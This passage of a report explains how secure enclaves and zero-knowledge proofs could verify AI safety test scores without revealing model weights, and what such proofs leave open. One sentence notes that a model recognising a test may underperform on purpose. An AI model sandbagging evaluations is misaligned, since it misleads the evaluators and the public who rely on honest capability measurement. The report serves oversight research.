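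Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the chip maker. In the pilot, though, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. The evaluators had to rely on the chip makers not to help Google, and on the chips to resist tampering by a company with physical access to them.

Enclaves have had weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that tamper with memory or infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing. The surrounding software can fail too. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, when it examined the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages with AI (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Users can refuse any enclave whose fingerprint shows an outdated version, but only after someone has discovered the flaw.

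Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers would make a forged score less likely, since a cheat would have to break the security of both chips. It would also make a leak more likely, because breaking the security of either one would reveal the weights and the questions. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so the method would be less reassuring to a government that suspects the United States could pressure them.

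### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true, and the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Here the statement might be "Weights with this fingerprint score 38% on these 150 questions." A *zkSNARK* is a short proof of this kind that anyone can check later without contacting the person who made it.

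In rough outline, the developer first commits to the weights, then runs the test and records every step of the calculation. It encodes this record in polynomials (formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1) so that one wrong step would produce a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at one random point out of 2^124, a false calculation will pass less than once in 10^31 attempts. Finally, the developer mixes in random numbers that hide the weights.

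A hash of everything the developer has already committed to determines the point, so the developer cannot pick a convenient one. Real systems combine many such checks.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to apply this to test scores for a range of real models. They kept the weights private but assumed that the test inputs were public. The largest language models they covered were small transformers.

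Later systems handle far larger models, although they mostly prove individual answers and not whole test scores:

| System | Largest model | Cost of proving | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text normally | Yes |

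The zkLLM and Sable figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and FlashProve's overhead comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to produce a proof on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether an answer came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper one substituted by a routing service. Anthropic developed FlashProve with academic partners, released the code, and demonstrated the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens.

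Sable covers a whole reply and up to 16,384 tokens of text, but each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Proving only a random sample of the calculation also saves money. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a 70-billion-parameter model, in a single run. Sampling can catch a developer that replaced the whole model, but it may miss a small change.

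### From one answer to a test score

At Sable's prices, proving a short test would be affordable. If each of the 150 questions in the invented extract took 4,096 tokens, ten tries at every question would require 1,500 proofs, which would take one GPU about 39 hours and cost about $96. The final step, counting the correct answers, is trivial for a multiple-choice test. If an AI model graded open-ended answers, the developer would have to prove the grader's work too, and no mathematical proof can cover a human grader's judgement.

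Such proofs are still far from feasible for tests of AI agents. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish UK AISI's simulated network, nearly 2,000 times the length of the longest text that Solberg measured.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the original. Sable and FlashProve require every step to be exact, but ordinary AI systems round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, so both replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. For two newer models, Sable's versions scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on a general knowledge test. A developer would have to sell the whole-number version or persuade readers that the difference does not matter for the danger in question.

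Zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the test questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them, so an evaluator worried about contamination would be better off with an enclave. There is no sign so far that any developer has attached a zero-knowledge proof to a safety score in a model report.

### What a proved score leaves open

None of these techniques shows that the test was well chosen. An enclave would sign the score whether the 150 questions were about school biology or weapons. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe might also choose questions so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them. Readers who see only a fingerprint of the questions cannot detect either problem, so someone they trust still has to read them.

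The proofs also do not show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A proved score shows that the model can do at least this well, but a safety claim needs evidence that it cannot do much better. The misleading 38% in the invented extract could come with a valid proof, but a reviewer who read the code behind the fingerprint could find out that the testers had left the safeguards on. An evaluator that supplies its own prompts, as Google's pilot allows, can also do its own elicitation, though a model that recognises the test may still underperform on purpose.

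A developer can also run many tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the highest scorer. Each of the 27 scores could have had a valid signature. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit in advance to a list of tests and log every run.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

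A company could prove a score for one set of weights and then sell access to another. To rule this out, it would also have to prove to customers that the answers they receive came from weights with the tested fingerprint.

With secure hardware, the company can also run its public service in enclaves. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave looks up the tested model's fingerprint in the public log and shuts down if the weights do not match. If they match, it signs each answer together with the customer's prompt, the fingerprint and the test score. This would be simple for customers, but the company would need chips with the right features. Song points out that the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

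Proving every answer with zero-knowledge proofs would currently be very expensive. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the company to prove particular answers. If users challenged a random 1% of answers and the company had secretly used a different model for 300 of them, users would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The company must not know which answers users will challenge, and it must fix the random choices in its model's output beforehand so that it cannot adjust them later to fit the answers.

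FlashProve-Next, which Song wrote as an independent researcher, is an attempt to do this without changing how a company runs its model. The commitment covers the weights, hidden instructions and number formats, and the proofs check random samples of the ordinary calculation, allowing a margin for rounding. At the default setting, a company could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has produced proofs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each taking 450 seconds of GPU time, and has begun testing larger models.

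A matching fingerprint would cover only what the company had included in it. If the filters that block dangerous requests run as separate programs, the company could weaken them without changing the weights. Every update to the model would change the fingerprint, so the company would have to repeat the test or explain why the old score still applied. Proofs attached to customers' answers don't cover models that the company uses only internally. To show that it was running no untested models internally, the company would have to account for all of its computing, which is close to what the highest level of audit would require.
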